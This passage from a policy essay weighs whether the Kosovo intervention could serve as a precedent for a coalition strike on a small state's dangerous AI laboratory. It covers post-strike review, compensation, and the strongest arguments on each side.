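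Review afterwards is the easiest safeguard to promise, and the Kosovo Commission is a reasonable model for it. After the war in Kosovo, investigators could open graves and interview refugees. Reviewers would find an AI case harder, because bombs may destroy the machines and records that would show what a laboratory was building. The coalition should preserve whatever evidence it can, and where possible disable or seize the chips instead of destroying them. Even with perfect records, reviewers could establish that the site was breaking the ban but not that it would have caused a catastrophe.

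Reviewers should therefore judge the decision on what the coalition knew when it attacked. They should also be able to order compensation if the site turns out to have been harmless. Agreeing to this beforehand would give the coalition a financial reason to check its evidence, although no payment would make up for the people it killed.

### The best case on each side

The best case for the Kosovo model assumes all of this has gone well. Two rival powers have given up the technology themselves. The small state has rejected a fair offer, survived sanctions and refused inspectors, and most of the world has voted that its project is a danger. Independent experts agree that the system is nearly ready and that its developers cannot control it. The coalition destroys one isolated site, stops the same night and pays for the damage. Refusing to call the strike "legitimate" because nobody had died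 yet would mean applying a rule made for massacres to a danger that may allow no second chance. NATO's claim to legitimacy in 1999 was weaker on authority and method, and probably on diplomacy.

The best argument against it is that real coalitions will not have all these advantages. They will be in a hurry, their evidence will be secret, and at least one member will have an AI program that benefits from the strike. If other governments accept a predicted catastrophe as sufficient reason for a strike, states that fear a foreign biology laboratory or a new weapon will expect to be allowed to strike too. Coalitions that do have the votes and the evidence may not need the model, because Russia or any other state protecting the target would find a veto harder to defend.

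The case for using the Kosovo model to justify an attack on a small state is stronger if that state has refused an inspection and both the Assembly and an independent panel have found the project dangerous. Without those findings, the world would have to trust the coalition's forecast, and the evidence available in December 2026 does not justify that trust. Against a nuclear power, the coalition would need those findings and also good reason to believe that a strike would remove the danger without starting a larger war.
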